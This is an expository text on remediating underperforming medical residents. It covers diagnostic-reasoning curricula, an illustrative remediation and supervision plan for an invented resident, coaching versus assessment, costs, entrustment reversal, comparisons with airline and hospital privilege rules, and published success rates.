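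7. The learner summarizes the case aloud and in writing, using abstract terms for onset, site, course and severity. "Her knee blew up last night" becomes "acute pain and swelling in a single joint".
8. The learner plans the tests for each diagnosis in order of priority and circles those that can't wait.
9. The learner recalls similar cases and considers how this patient differs from them, and from the patients for whom experts wrote the published guidelines.
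10. The learner writes a treatment plan for each leading diagnosis, covering drugs, patient education, referrals and follow-up, and circles whatever is most urgent.

The learner repeats steps 1 to 4 on new cases, usually for 10 to 20 cycles, until the specialist thinks the skill is secure or they have covered the main complaints in the specialty. Steps 5 and 6 also repeat over many cases.

The plan makes the learner write something down at every stage of reasoning that usually goes unspoken. A teacher who sees a good list B and an empty list C knows what to work on next. The learner also forms hypotheses before asking questions, so they ask about the swollen leg because a clot is already on the list.

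Nobody knows which steps matter. The teachers saw the most progress with the grid that learners fill in during the early steps and with the summaries in step 7, but they had no measurements to back this up. Guerrasio and Aagaard also can't tell whether the curriculum helped learners or whether they simply benefited from the attention. Parsons and colleagues criticize the plan for treating every learner alike, and their coaches concentrate on the skill identified in the first assessment. No one has directly compared the two approaches, though concentrating on one skill seems sensible.

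### What the written plan contains

Once the program knows the cause, it has to write down what the resident will do about it and how everyone will know whether it worked. Mayo Clinic's *Probation and Dismissal* policy says that a formal warning should include a clear description of the deficiencies with examples, a remedial plan, the next course of action with a timeline, and signatures. Goodrich and colleagues ask for more, including where each concern came from, how the program will monitor the resident, and when the resident and director will meet. The resident also needs a copy of the grievance and due process policies. Taking these together with the need to name a coach, a usable plan has eight parts:

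- the observed deficits, with dated examples
- the target behavior
- the activities
- the coach
- how often someone will observe the resident
- the deadline
- the standard that the resident must meet
- the consequence of missing it

*Implementing recommendations to optimise professional support in the medical workplace* (Reynolds, Lloyd and colleagues, 2025) recommends that feedback about behavior describe specific events with a date and time, and that it come ideally from more than one source, and from patients where possible. A resident can dispute "poor judgment" much more easily than an account of what happened to one patient on 14 October.

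Dr. Moran is an invented first-year resident in internal medicine. Three people on two wards have recorded concerns about her. Her in-training exam score is above average, and the other first-year residents on both wards are coping. An interview turns up poor sleep but no illness. When she thinks aloud through four cases, she names a single diagnosis at the start and then collects facts until one seems to fit it. The program concludes that her problem is hypothesis generation. Her plan is below, beside one that a busy director might write in ten minutes.

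| Part | Dr. Moran's plan | Vague version |
|---|---|---|
| Deficits | 14 October: left a lung clot off the list for a breathless patient a week after surgery. 2 November: took a 50-minute history of chest pain without asking about exertion. 19 November: ordered 22 tests for a patient who had fainted. | "Weak clinical judgment" |
| Target behavior | Before examining a new patient, names the likely diagnoses and the two or three most dangerous ones, and asks questions that separate them | "Improve clinical reasoning" |
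| Activities | Colorado's steps 1 to 7 on 15 cases, in two protected hours a week | "Read more about common presentations" |
| Coach | A named attending from another ward, who gives no ratings | "Faculty will provide support" |
| Observation | An attending watches two admissions a week and writes a short note the same day | "Closer supervision" |
| Deadline | 1 December to 28 February, with a review on 15 January | "Reassess in the spring" |
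| Standard | Shows the target behavior in at least 16 of 20 cases in February, judged by doctors who have not coached her | "Satisfactory progress" |
| Consequence | If she meets it, ordinary training resumes. If she narrowly misses it, she gets one six-week extension. Otherwise the director will seek approval for probation. | "Further action may follow" |

On 1 December the director goes through the plan with Dr. Moran and her coach, and Dr. Moran signs it. By the January review, attendings have watched 13 admissions, and she has shown the target behavior in nine. All four misses involved abdominal pain, so the coach drops the chest pain cases and spends the rest of January on abdominal ones. In February she succeeds in 17 of 20 cases, and the director closes the plan in writing. Under the plan she signed, a score of 15 would have led to the extension.

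The vague plan starts to fail at the first meeting, because Dr. Moran can't say what she should do differently on her next admission. She reads a lot. In January the director finds no notes from anyone who has watched her, only a form that calls her pleasant and hard-working. By spring, two attendings think she has improved and one doesn't, but they have seen different patients and looked for different things. The committee can't say whether she has met the standard, since nobody set one. It will probably extend the plan unchanged or quietly let it lapse, and the problem may well return the following year, when she is supervising first-year residents at night. If the program puts her on probation instead, she can fairly object that it never told her what she had to do.

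The standard in the better plan asks for 20 cases because a handful can easily mislead. Imagine one resident who shows the target behavior in 60% of cases and another who does so in 90%. If the cases are independent and the pass mark is always 80%, their chances of passing are:

| Cases assessed | Needed to pass | Resident at 60% passes | Resident at 90% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 34% | 92% |
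| 10 | 8 | 17% | 93% |
| 20 | 16 | 5% | 96% |

With five cases, a third of the residents who still have the problem would pass by luck. Real cases vary in difficulty, so the true error rates would differ, but more cases still help. Some could be written cases or encounters with actors who play patients, which are much easier to schedule than night admissions.

Remediation plans in pediatrics usually last three months, which is also the minimum probation in most Mayo Clinic programs. Colorado's reasoning plan took about four to six weeks, while half of US family medicine directors in 2023 said successful completion usually took 6 to 12 months. Guerrasio and Aagaard point out that a shorter plan disrupts fewer schedules and leaves fewer patients in the care of an underperforming resident. However, a short plan may end before anyone has seen the resident handle enough different problems.

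### Separate the coach from the judge

Dr. Moran's coach gives no ratings. Goodrich and colleagues call it critical to separate the people who oversee a plan from the resident's coach or advocate, and Reynolds and colleagues recommend that the coach have no role in summative judgments. The separation is mainly meant to help residents be honest with their coaches. A resident who expects her coach to vote on her future has a strong reason to hide that she doesn't understand heart failure, and the coach can't help her with it if she does. At Virginia, the coach collects comments from ward supervisors with the trainee's permission but does not pass them to program leaders, and nobody uses them for Milestones ratings.

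The drawback of this separation is that the committee has to decide without the knowledge of the coach, who often understands the resident's thinking better than anyone. Virginia compromises a little by having its remediation program and program leaders decide together when coaching ends, although for trainees on a formal remediation plan, program leaders make the decision with input from the competency committee. Confidentiality also needs an exception for when a coach sees a resident about to harm a patient, and it would be better to include this in the plan at the start than to surprise the resident with it later.

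The people who test the resident at the end should not have taught her. A coach who has spent 30 hours with a resident wants those hours to have worked, and may judge how much she has improved instead of whether she meets the standard. The resident may also do better with a familiar teacher's cases and hints than she would alone. At Colorado, independent faculty reassessed learners as part of routine clinical assessment, without knowing that the learners were in remediation. They used simulated patients, written reasoning tests, repeated rotations, observed encounters and discussions of the learners' own charts. The rotation or program director then used the results to decide whether remediation had succeeded.

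Blind reassessment is harder in a small program, where everyone knows who is in trouble. It can also be unsafe, because an attending who doesn't know that a resident is in remediation may leave her alone with a patient too soon. A reasonable compromise is to tell the attendings responsible for patients but not the assessors of simulated and written cases. At Virginia, the trainee's competency committee does the reassessment. Its members are not the coaches, but they usually know about the referral because the committee identified the performance concern.

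Programs may skip reassessment after remediation more often than they should. Swatan and colleagues found it in only three of their 20 studies. Some of the others may have done it without reporting it, but without a reported reassessment, readers have little reason to believe that the resident improved.

In *Clinical Reasoning & Judgment*, a one-page guide from Northeast Ohio Medical University (NEOMED), the learner and the remediation team agree on the goals and the method of reassessment at their first meeting, before any teaching starts.

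### How remediation might change a doctor

A good plan can still fail if the resident follows it without commitment. A group of British researchers has spent several years studying what makes doctors change, using realist evaluation. Researchers using this method look for the circumstances (context) in which a program triggers a response in people (mechanism) that leads to a result (outcome), as well as asking whether the program works on average. For example, a promise of confidentiality may make a doctor feel safe enough to speak openly, so that the doctor and the supporter come to agree on what went wrong.

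The group's 2021 review covered 141 studies worldwide. It concluded that remediation works when it develops a doctor's insight and motivation and then reinforces the new behavior. The studies contained too little detailed evidence to test this theory, and they mostly treated poor performance as a problem in the individual doctor. *Optimising professional support for doctors who experience work performance issues* (Brennan, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) followed up with interviews of 29 doctors who had received support and 16 staff who provided it, across seven sites in England. It describes a process with roughly four stages.

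Remediation starts with trust in the process and in the people running it. Programs earn that trust by keeping conversations confidential and being candid about timelines and expectations. A plan that states the deadline and the threat of probation may therefore damage trust less than a kind but vague one. Doctors who feel safe can then gain insight, which in this account means understanding their situation as well as themselves. A supportive person gives challenging feedback, and the doctor works out which parts of the problem are their own responsibility. Sometimes the two agree that the problem lies in the team or the workplace, and they discuss how to cope with it.

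Motivation depends on knowing what will happen next, believing the goal is achievable, and having some control, so Brennan and colleagues want programs to write plans with the doctor. In the last stage, practice, the doctor makes changes at work. Brennan and colleagues add that a culture in which coworkers look down on anyone who asks for help can undermine all of this. The Virginia coaches seem to share this worry, since they avoid the word "remediation" except when referring to official policy.

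The account is plausible and fits other evidence, such as the finding that Dutch trainees who fought their dismissals mostly lacked self-awareness. But it says little about compulsory remediation, because only two of the 29 doctors had been ordered to attend. The main reason for attending was mental health support for 38%, career support or a return after illness for another 40%, and performance for only 7%, or two doctors, who may not be the same two. Someone who seeks help for burnout usually has a reason to trust the helper, while a resident whose director has just sent a warning letter may reasonably wonder whom the helper works for. Trust may matter even more for that resident and be much harder to build, but two interviews aren't enough to show whether or how it can be done.

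No one has shown that following the group's advice improves results, either. Reynolds and colleagues took the 14 recommendations from the 2021 review to five British organizations and held 12 workshops over about a year. None of the organizations adopted a new recommendation in that time, although some were already following part of the advice.

### What a remediation costs

The main resource remediation requires is faculty time. At Colorado, remediating a reasoning deficit took a mean of 29.6 hours, about 20 face to face and nine by email. The median was 18 hours and the range was 2 to 100, so a few learners needed far more time than the rest. According to Parsons and colleagues, the Colorado mean for residents alone was about 40 hours.

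Virginia's coaches spent an average of almost 23 hours per trainee, ranging from 10 to 49. Nine of those hours were with the trainee, and the rest went on preparation. Coaching the 38 trainees took about 870 hours over five years, or roughly 175 hours a year. This excludes the time of ward supervisors who carry on the teaching, and neither program's figure includes all the work of finding the cause. Virginia pays for both the coaches' hours and a half-time remediation specialist, which a small program may not be able to afford.

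A 2018 estimate for surgical training put the cost of one remediation at $3,400 to $5,300, counting faculty, resident and administrative time. Faculty spent about 16 to 21 hours on each. Technical skills, such as operating, were the most expensive to remediate. The cost is small compared with that of training a surgeon for several years, but the faculty hours come from senior doctors who would otherwise be seeing patients.

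Across all 151 learners in the Colorado data, Guerrasio and colleagues found that each hour of face-to-face faculty time was associated with 2.6% lower odds of a bad outcome, such as probation or withdrawal. Ten more hours would correspond to about 23% lower odds. But among the 53 learners with reasoning deficits, those who ended up on probation or worse had received significantly more faculty time than the others. Faculty probably gave more time to the learners who were struggling most, so neither result shows what an additional hour would do for a particular resident.

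## Restoring closer supervision

Under Dr. Moran's plan, an attending watches two of her admissions a week. In a week of four night shifts she might admit 20 patients. If her supervisor is only available by phone for the other 18, watching two helps her learn and lets the attending measure her progress, but it does little to protect the other patients. She still tends to settle on one diagnosis too early, and her reasoning may go unchecked until morning.

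### Protecting patients and teaching the resident

A program that stops trusting a resident's work has to protect patients immediately and help the resident improve over the coming months. Closer supervision can do both, but protecting patients is reason enough for it. A supervisor who approves every order before nurses act on it will catch many dangerous mistakes, even if the resident learns nothing. Coaching may greatly improve the resident's reasoning over several months without protecting patients in the meantime.

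Written policies often merge the two. The University of British Columbia's *Postgraduate Medical Education Resident Assessment* (2025) defines formal remediation as a period of more frequent and formal assessment and supervision for a resident at risk of failing. Oregon Health & Science University's *Procedures for Addressing House Officer Performance Deficiencies* (2026) covers training, education and supervision in a single process ("house officer" is an older term for a resident). A single process means less paperwork, but it can delay supervision until someone has found the cause and written a plan, which may take weeks. It can also end supervision on the plan's deadline, whether or not the resident is safe. A resident who hears that the extra supervision is for her own education can also reasonably ask to drop it when it isn't teaching her anything.

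According to a review in the *Journal of Graduate Medical Education*, quoted in MDLinx's *Can I get fired as a resident?*, a program's responsibility to remediate "does not supersede its duty to protect patients from potential harm." The simplest way to respect this priority is probably to write a short supervision order that takes effect at once, and write the remediation plan when the program knows what is wrong.

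### Immediate removal or a step back

An attending who doubts a resident can start watching more closely on the same shift without asking anyone, but only with the attending's own patients. Changing supervision on every ward requires a decision by the program director. The ACGME describes residents' independence as conditional, so a director who restores supervision is using an existing power.

Taking a resident off patient care is a much bigger step, but it can be quicker to order than probation. At PCOM, an osteopathic medical college in Philadelphia, the program director only has to believe that a deficiency could compromise patient safety. The resident then leaves direct patient care and goes on administrative leave while the program investigates. Before probation can start, the director has to inform the official in charge of all the institution's residencies and get the graduate medical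 education committee to act. The faster process for removal makes sense because a program can't leave patients at risk until a committee meets, and removal during an investigation isn't a finding of fault. The resident may find that hard to believe, though, since colleagues will notice the absence and a suspension brings in the institution's grievance and due process policies.

The need to remove a trainee from patient care depends largely on whether a supervisor in the room could prevent the harm. Dr. Moran reasons badly, but a supervisor who hears her plan before she carries it out can correct it, so she can keep seeing patients. A resident who comes to work drunk should go home. A resident whom the program suspects of inventing examination findings should probably go home too, at least until someone has looked into it, because supervisors can't recheck everything a resident reports. Removing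 everyone the program worries about would protect patients, but it would give supervisors who already hesitate to record concerns another reason to keep quiet.

### What changes for Dr. Moran

Suppose the program cleared Dr. Moran in September to admit patients at night with a supervisor available by phone. On 20 November, the day after her third documented lapse, the director withdraws that permission. The director doesn't wait for her remediation plan to start on 1 December, because the patients she admits before then also need protection.

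| Duty | Until 20 November | From 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting a new patient at night | Sees the patient alone and phones if she wants help | A senior doctor is present for the history, examination and plan |
| First orders for that patient | Take effect when she signs them | Take effect when the senior doctor approves them, except in an emergency |
| A new symptom in a patient already on the ward | Assesses the patient and phones if worried | Assesses the patient and phones every time before treating |
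| Routine requests, such as renewing a prescription | Handles alone | No change |
| Daytime ward patients with a settled diagnosis | Attending reviews them on daily rounds | No change |
| Follow-up visits in clinic | Attending is available in the clinic | No change |
| Simple procedures she has been cleared to do | Does alone | No change |
| Discharge letters and updates to families | Handles alone | No change |

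The third row changes although it isn't about admissions. Dr. Moran considers too few possible diagnoses, which puts any patient with an unexplained problem at risk. If the director withdrew only "night admissions", Dr. Moran could still miss a clot in a patient who had been on the ward for a week.

A different cause would call for different restrictions. A resident who reasons well but loses track of tasks might still admit patients alone, but no more than two a night. If a resident had written up examinations that never took place, the program could no longer rely on any of that resident's unobserved work, including clinic visits and discharge letters.

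The table also replaces "phones if worried" with "phones every time", because a resident who doesn't think of the dangerous diagnosis has no reason to worry. An instruction to call about seriously ill patients would fail in the cases where Dr. Moran needs help, so the program has to tie the call to something she can't overlook, such as a new symptom. A fixed rule may also make calling less embarrassing. In *Residents’ Experiences of Learning, Working, and Developing in Entrustable Professional Activity-Based Training*, an interview study of Dutch pediatric residents, several said that once entrusted with an activity, they felt they had to justify asking for supervision in fairly simple cases.

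### Telling the next shift

The order only works if the night supervisor knows about it. When supervisors meet a new trainee, they first presume what the trainee can do from the trainee's stage of training and what others have reported, according to *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training* (Wiese, Kilty and Bennett, 2018), which drew on 90 studies of how trainees and senior doctors work together. An uninformed supervisor will therefore presume that Dr. Moran can do whatever first-year residents usually do by December. Because residents keep changing wards, the program has to pass on the restriction again every few weeks.

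The night supervisor, the senior resident and the nurse in charge need to know what Dr. Moran may do and whom to call, but not why. The letter setting out her deficiencies is usually unsuitable for this, and often they wouldn't be allowed to see it. OHSU, for instance, treats its whole deficiency process as peer review, and hospitals generally keep peer-review records confidential. The program needs a separate working instruction that states the duties and leaves out the history.

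If notices named only residents in trouble, the whole hospital would learn who they are. It would be better to list what every resident may do, perhaps on the same screen as the night's schedule, so that Dr. Moran's entry looks like the others. Nurses could then look up whether a resident may start a treatment instead of asking the resident. Keeping the list current for every resident and activity is a lot of work, which is probably one reason to sort permissions by year of training instead.

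### When closer supervision ends

*What is the Prevalence and Success of Remediation of Emergency Medicine Residents?*, a survey of US programs, found that remediation lasted an average of 8.2 months and ranged from one month to more than three years. Few hospitals could put a second doctor beside a resident every night for that long, so a program will be under pressure to relax supervision before the remediation plan is finished.

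A set date helps ensure that someone reviews the restriction, but the program should lift it only when the resident has shown that she can do the work safely. This is hard to judge because Dr. Moran may do better with a senior doctor in the room than she would alone, since the senior doctor's expression may alert her that she has missed something.

An intermediate stage helps with this. Dr. Moran sees the patient alone and writes down her possible diagnoses and her plan. The senior doctor then sees the patient before any non-urgent order takes effect. This still protects the patient from most of her mistakes and gives the program a record of what she thinks of without help. If her lists are good over enough cases, she can go back to supervision by phone for admissions. The program can relax the rule about new symptoms separately, since it may have seen her handle many more of those.

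### Reversing an entrustment decision

Specialists in medical education have written much more about deciding that a trainee is ready for less supervision than about reversing that decision. *Overview of most literature about EPAs and related concepts 2005*, a bibliography that runs to 2025, sorts publications on entrustable professional activities under about 100 headings, including hernia repair, chiropractic and discharge summaries. None is for withdrawing or reversing entrustment, though some papers listed under supervision or safety may discuss it. The literature on struggling residents also concentrates on earlier steps. In *Managing residents in difficulty within CBME residency educational systems*, a review of 63 papers, the most common themes were identifying deficiencies (33 papers) and defining and classifying them (19).

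Expiry dates are the closest thing to a theory of reversing entrustment. Jonker (2026), in *“Best Before…” and “Use By…” dates in relation to Entrustable Professional Activities*, explains that a full description of an entrustable professional activity states how long an entrustment decision lasts if the doctor never practises the activity. After that, it may be advisable to supervise the doctor until colleagues trust them again. There is no evidence on how long entrustment should last, and Jonker says that researchers have paid little attention to what happens after entrustment.

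Jonker had faced this problem himself when he returned to pediatric anesthesia after two and a half years away. On his first day, he suggested to the coordinating anesthesiologist that he should work under indirect supervision, and the colleague laughed it off. Jonker had more than a decade of experience in the field, so the colleague may well have been right, but no one had a procedure for finding out. The expiry date also covers only skills that fade from disuse, so it gives no guidance about a resident who admits patients every night and does it badly.

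Reversal may get so little attention partly because formal entrustment often changes less than it is meant to. Sigurdsson and ten Cate (2024), in *Do summative entrustment decisions actually lead to entrustment?*, surveyed Dutch dermatology residents about a simple outpatient activity. Most of the 24 who replied said that residents cleared to work unsupervised generally did so. But in university hospitals, 36% of residents at that level said they still had to ask for supervision. The Dutch pediatric residents also said that some supervisors seemed reluctant to let entrusted residents decide when they needed help.

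Supervisors also withdraw trust without telling anyone. A pediatric supervisor quoted in *Exploring the Failed Implementation of an Entrustable Professional Activities-Based Curriculum* believes everything some residents report by phone, but says "there are people who call me, I believe nothing." The supervisor would reconsider every assessment by those residents very carefully. Such reversals are probably common, and they protect the patient. But the resident may never find out why the supervisor is asking so many questions, and the next supervisor starts again from the usual presumption.

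Programs can also stop monitoring trainees once they have formally decided to trust them. Al-Diery, Marotti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Numbers*, followed 17 Australian pharmacy interns who had to collect at least ten observations showing that they could do a core activity independently, with a supervisor stepping in when needed. Some interns said that feedback dwindled once they had reached that level, and some felt that supervisors had entrusted them too early. The interns' median self-rating for dispensing medicines fell from 4 to 3 late in the year, though with so few people this could easily be chance (p = 0.16). A program that stops observing interns after ten observations would miss a real decline.

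### Lost practice and extra work

Restoring closer supervision can take away practice that the resident needs to improve. Wiese and colleagues found that trainees with micromanaging supervisors participated less in the work, felt frustrated and undervalued, and were poorly prepared for independent practice. *How preceptors develop trust in continuity clinic residents* cites research suggesting that trainees grow most when they work with less supervision at the edge of their competence. Trainees whom nobody trusts may end up as passive observers, according to *Factors influencing novice supervisors’ trust decisions in postgraduate family medicine training*. But in the studies Wiese and colleagues reviewed, too little supervision left trainees overwhelmed and afraid that nobody would recognize their limits.

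Unlike immediate removal from patient care, closer supervision can protect patients while Dr. Moran keeps practicing. How much practice she loses depends on what the senior doctor does in the room. If the senior doctor stays silent until she has named her possible diagnoses and proposed a plan, she does almost all of the reasoning herself and the patient is still protected. This is slower, and a tired senior doctor with four other patients waiting will be tempted to ask the questions and announce the diagnosis, which leaves Dr. Moran watching someone else admit a patient.

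Closer supervision may also help some residents. One of the Dutch pediatric residents failed to gain entrustment at the first attempt and dreaded returning to the department. Looking back, the resident didn't see the delay as a failure and said it had led to clearer goals, more requests for help and more confidence. This is one person's account of a delay, and losing permission already granted may feel much worse.

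The extra work for colleagues is easier to estimate. Suppose Dr. Moran works 20 night shifts during three months of restriction and admits five patients on each, and a senior doctor spends 45 extra minutes on every admission. That adds up to 75 hours, more than three times the average of about 23 hours that Virginia's coaches spent on each trainee. At the same rate, a restriction lasting 8.2 months would take about 205 hours. The published costs of remediation mostly leave these hours out, so a program that budgets only for coaching will badly underestimate the staff time it needs.

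If no senior doctor is free at night, the program may have to move Dr. Moran to days and give her night shifts to the other residents. If eight residents share 90 nights, the other seven would each work one or two extra. If only four share them, the other three would each go from 22 or 23 nights to 30, so a small program has a much stronger incentive to leave a resident it has doubts about on the schedule. Supervising every resident closely, to avoid singling anyone out, would take even more of senior doctors' time. Ten Cate and Schumacher warn that rules requiring a specialist to see every patient push work up to senior doctors and give trainees fewer chances to become independent.

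Peers who take on extra nights may resent it, but there is little research on how residents see a colleague in remediation. Wyatt, Seide and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Hear Me?*, interviewed 15 practicing physicians with military careers who had been through remediation as medical students 5 to 15 years earlier. They still vividly remembered feeling disoriented and having a strained relationship with their community. Wyatt and colleagues link the strain to separation, the first stage of a rite of passage, when a person breaks away from their group. However, medical students don't carry a share of the night admissions, and the interviews don't include the classmates' side. The Geneva residents who called the subject taboo were not known to be struggling. A resident who loses night shifts probably also loses some contact with the people who work them, so a program that moves Dr. Moran to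 days should make sure that she isn't alone there.

### Airline pilots and hospital doctors

US airline pilots work under much firmer rules, in Part 121 of the federal aviation regulations. Section 121.441 requires captains to pass a proficiency check at least once every 12 months, on a list of maneuvers that includes handling an engine failure on takeoff. If a pilot fails a maneuver, the examiner may give extra training during the check and let the pilot repeat it. A pilot who still can't perform satisfactorily may not serve on any Part 121 flight, and the airline may not use them on one, until they pass a proficiency check. Many large airlines instead use an alternative program, approved by the Federal Aviation Administration, that has its own evaluations.

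A separate rule, section 121.415, requires every airline training program to regularly analyze individual pilots' performance to identify those with deficiencies or repeated failures, and to have methods for retraining and tracking them. Airline rules therefore separate retraining from the decision to let a pilot fly again, while residency policies merge the two. However well remedial training goes, a pilot returns to the line only after passing a check.

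The airline rules also set an expiry date, which Jonker lacks. Section 121.439 requires three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the preceding 90 days, and a pilot who lapses must regain currency under supervision or in an approved simulator. The interval may not be exactly right, but it is clear to everyone involved.

A residency couldn't simply copy the complete ban. A grounded pilot can practise engine failures in a simulator while reserve crews cover the flights, but a resident learns mostly from real patients, and other residents have to cover her work. Grounding a pilot for failing a single maneuver also makes sense because nobody can choose which flight will lose an engine, whereas Dr. Moran's work is easier to divide up.

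Hospitals divide up the work of fully qualified doctors in a similar way, by granting each doctor privileges, or permissions to provide particular kinds of care. When a doctor's competence is in doubt, the hospital can begin a focused professional practice evaluation, a period of monitoring aimed at the privilege in question. Under standard MS.08.01.01 of the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, the medical staff must define in advance what triggers monitoring, how to draw up a monitoring plan for the particular privilege, how to decide how long it lasts, and when an outside reviewer is necessary. Monitoring can mean reading charts, watching the doctor work, simulation or talking to colleagues.

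| | Residency | Airline pilots | Focused evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | Judgment of supervisors and the program director | A failed check | Triggers that the medical staff defined in advance |
| Work affected | Whatever the director decides | All Part 121 flying | The privilege in question |
| When it ends | When the program is satisfied, or when the plan runs out | When the pilot passes a check | After a period set by a method defined in advance |
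| Outside judge | Optional | An FAA inspector may give the check, but it is often the airline's own check pilot | Required in circumstances defined in advance |

The Joint Commission standard sets the procedure, but each hospital decides how much to review. One could comply by reading ten charts and another by watching three operations. The evaluation alone doesn't restrict what the doctor may do. Reading charts may reveal poor care only after patients have received it, so a hospital with urgent doubts must also limit the doctor's privileges. That has much more serious legal consequences in the US. A hospital that restricts a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days after a professional review of competence or conduct must report it to the National Practitioner Data Bank, which other hospitals check before granting privileges.

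Written triggers would be the easiest practice for residency programs to borrow. A program could decide in July that after two documented failures to consider a dangerous diagnosis, a senior doctor will be present for a resident's night admissions until the director has reviewed the cases. In Dr. Moran's case, the rule would have applied on 2 November, after her second lapse, rather than on 20 November. Supervisors would also find it easier to document a second lapse if they knew it would lead to a few supervised nights rather than a hearing.

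Hospitals also carry out a focused evaluation whenever a doctor receives a new privilege, even if nobody has doubts about the doctor. Most doctors have therefore gone through one, which makes a later evaluation less shameful. Residents also start out under direct supervision, but programs rarely bring it back except for someone in trouble. If every resident had a few observed nights each year, Dr. Moran's colleagues would be less surprised to see a senior doctor beside her, and the program might notice sooner when another resident needed closer supervision.

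## Whether remediation works

A senior doctor in the room protects Dr. Moran's patients whether or not her reasoning improves. The coaching is harder to justify, because it is worth the faculty's time only if it makes her a better doctor than she would otherwise have been. In published studies, roughly eight or nine in ten residents whose remediation had ended succeeded. But none of these studies compared them with similar residents who got no remediation, and most counted a resident as a success if the program let the resident finish.

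### The reported success rates

Guerrasio and colleagues reported that remediation succeeded for 90% of the 151 people in the Colorado program, who included medical students and fully qualified doctors as well as residents. At the University of Toronto, a board of examiners decides what happens to residents whose own programs have already tried to help them. It dealt with 100 such residents between 1999 and 2009. *Resident remediation* (Yudin, 2015) covers 85 residents who had remediation at McMaster University, also in Ontario, between 1996 and 2012. *Residents in trouble* (Reamy and Harman, 2006) covers 25 years of records at one US family medicine residency.

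Program directors supplied most of the other figures from memory. For pediatrics, Physician's Weekly summarizes the 2025 publication of the survey by Nelsen and colleagues. The summary lists 195 surveyed programs, which fits the 50.8% response rate better than the 199 on the group's earlier poster. The review by Swatan and colleagues includes Virginia's results for trainees with reasoning problems.

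| Program or survey | Evidence | What counted as success | Result | Success among finished cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2006–2012 | Program records, 151 learners | The program's judgment, after independent reassessment | 90% succeeded | 90%, as reported |
| Toronto, 1999–2009 | Board records, 100 residents | Finishing residency | 78 finished, 17 left, 5 still training | 82% |
| McMaster, 1996–2012 | Board files, 85 residents | Finishing the training program | 60 finished, 13 did not, 12 still training | 82% |
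| One family medicine residency, 1978–2003 | Program records, about 21 residents in trouble | Graduating | 90% graduated | 90% |
| US emergency medicine, 2014 | Directors of 126 programs, 351 residents | Whatever the director called successful | 59.9% succeeded, 8.7% failed, 31.3% still in remediation | 87% |
| Virginia reasoning program, 2017–2022 | Program records, 38 trainees | Graduating in good standing | 21 graduated, 12 still training in good standing, 5 left | 81% |
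| US pediatrics, 2021–2022 | Leaders of 99 programs, 288 residents | Completing remediation | 262 succeeded | 91% |
| US family medicine, 2017 and 2023 | 267 and 271 directors | The director's judgment | More programs in 2023 succeeded with at least 76% of their residents; no clear change in the share that succeeded with all | No overall rate |

The emergency medicine rate of 59.9% includes in its denominator the nearly one-third of residents who were still in remediation when their directors answered. Among those who had finished, 87% succeeded (59.9 / 68.6), close to Colorado's 90%. Swatan and colleagues give a range of 55% to 100% across nine studies. The 55% seems to be Virginia's figure, which leaves out the 12 trainees who were doing well but hadn't graduated yet.

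Unfinished cases may turn out worse than finished ones, though. The emergency medicine residents still in remediation had already spent an average of 8.5 months in it, compared with 8.0 months for those who succeeded. If half of the unfinished cases eventually failed, the overall success rate would be about 76%.

Success rates also depend on how serious a resident's problems must be to count. Toronto's board saw only 3% of the university's residents, and all of them had already had help. The emergency medicine directors also counted informal remediation. A program that counts mild cases will probably report a higher success rate than one that doesn't, even if its teaching is no better.

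The definition of success can matter just as much. Of the 53 Colorado learners with reasoning deficits, 51 (96%) passed their reassessment, but only 38 (72%) graduated or continued in good standing. Six transferred to other residencies, four graduated after a period on probation, two medical students were still on probation, and one resident chose a non-clinical career. Most of these learners also had other deficits, so a learner could correct the reasoning deficit and still get into trouble over something else.

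Pediatric program leaders reported that 91% of their residents succeeded, but only 66.3% of the leaders rated their own remediation process effective or very effective. Those who rated it lower may have been thinking of how much work it took, or of residents who got through without improving much. Leaders of programs with higher success rates were more satisfied, but this is weak evidence that either measure is accurate, because the same people reported both.

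### Who fails

*What is the Prevalence and Success of Remediation of Emergency Medicine Residents?* has the most detailed figures on failure. The percentages below exclude residents still in remediation. A resident with several deficits appears in several rows.

| Residents in remediation | Succeeded | Failed | Share of finished cases that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started in first year | 40 | 11 | 22% |
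| Started in second year | 103 | 11 | 10% |
| Started in third or fourth year | 54 | 5 | 8% |
| Medical knowledge deficit | 127 | 16 | 11% |
| Professionalism deficit | 51 | 13 | 20% |
| Practice-based learning deficit | 14 | 8 | 36% |
| One deficient competency | 102 | 11 | 10% |
| Four or more deficient competencies | 10 | 8 | 44% |

**Professionalism.** Residents with professionalism problems failed about twice as often as those with knowledge problems. In Colorado, poor professionalism was the only predictor of probation. But probation is partly a disciplinary measure, and directors may be quicker to use it for a resident who lies than for one who lacks knowledge, so the link doesn't prove that professionalism is harder to teach. In Toronto, 10 of the 17 residents who left had professionalism problems (59%), compared with 34 of the 78 who finished (44%), but with so few people this difference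 could easily be chance.

There are still good reasons to expect remediation to fail more often for professionalism problems. A resident who lacks knowledge can use existing question banks and review courses, but programs often have no obvious method for helping a resident who is rude to nurses. Yudin found no clear description of any strategy for 13 of the 43 McMaster residents with behavioral weaknesses. Some emergency medicine directors also attributed residents' trouble to "personality flaws" and commented that these can't really change. Directors who believe this may give up sooner.

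The failure rate for practice-based learning is even higher, though it is based on only 22 finished cases. Remediation requires more or less the skill this competency covers, learning from one's own work. A resident who can't learn from feedback on a night admission will probably also struggle to learn from a coach's feedback.

Of the first-year residents whose remediation had ended, more than a fifth failed. Programs expect little of new residents, so those who enter remediation in their first year probably have unusually serious problems. Directors may also be reluctant to fail someone who is a few months from graduating. Neither explanation is a reason to delay remediation. In the 2023 family medicine survey, residents were more likely to succeed when the program found a knowledge deficit in the first half of the first year.

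In emergency medicine, successful remediations lasted 8.0 months on average and unsuccessful ones 9.9. Each additional month was associated with 9% lower odds of success. The most likely reason is that residents who improve quickly finish early, while programs extend remediation for those who aren't improving. Cutting every plan to six months would not make residents more competent.

The emergency medicine researchers also tried to separate these factors with a statistical model, but it had to estimate 13 effects from about 29 failures. It put the odds of success for residents with four or more deficits at 838 times the odds for residents with one, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 17.9 million. The simple counts point the other way, since 44% of the residents with four or more deficits failed. The model included both the individual deficits and the number of deficits, which made their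 effects very hard to separate. The counts are a better guide, although they can't show whether professionalism matters separately from having many problems at once.

### What didn't predict success

In the 2023 family medicine survey, the share of residents who succeeded was unrelated to the number of faculty members trained in remediation, the director's own training, the program's size and type, or the hours spent teaching professionalism.

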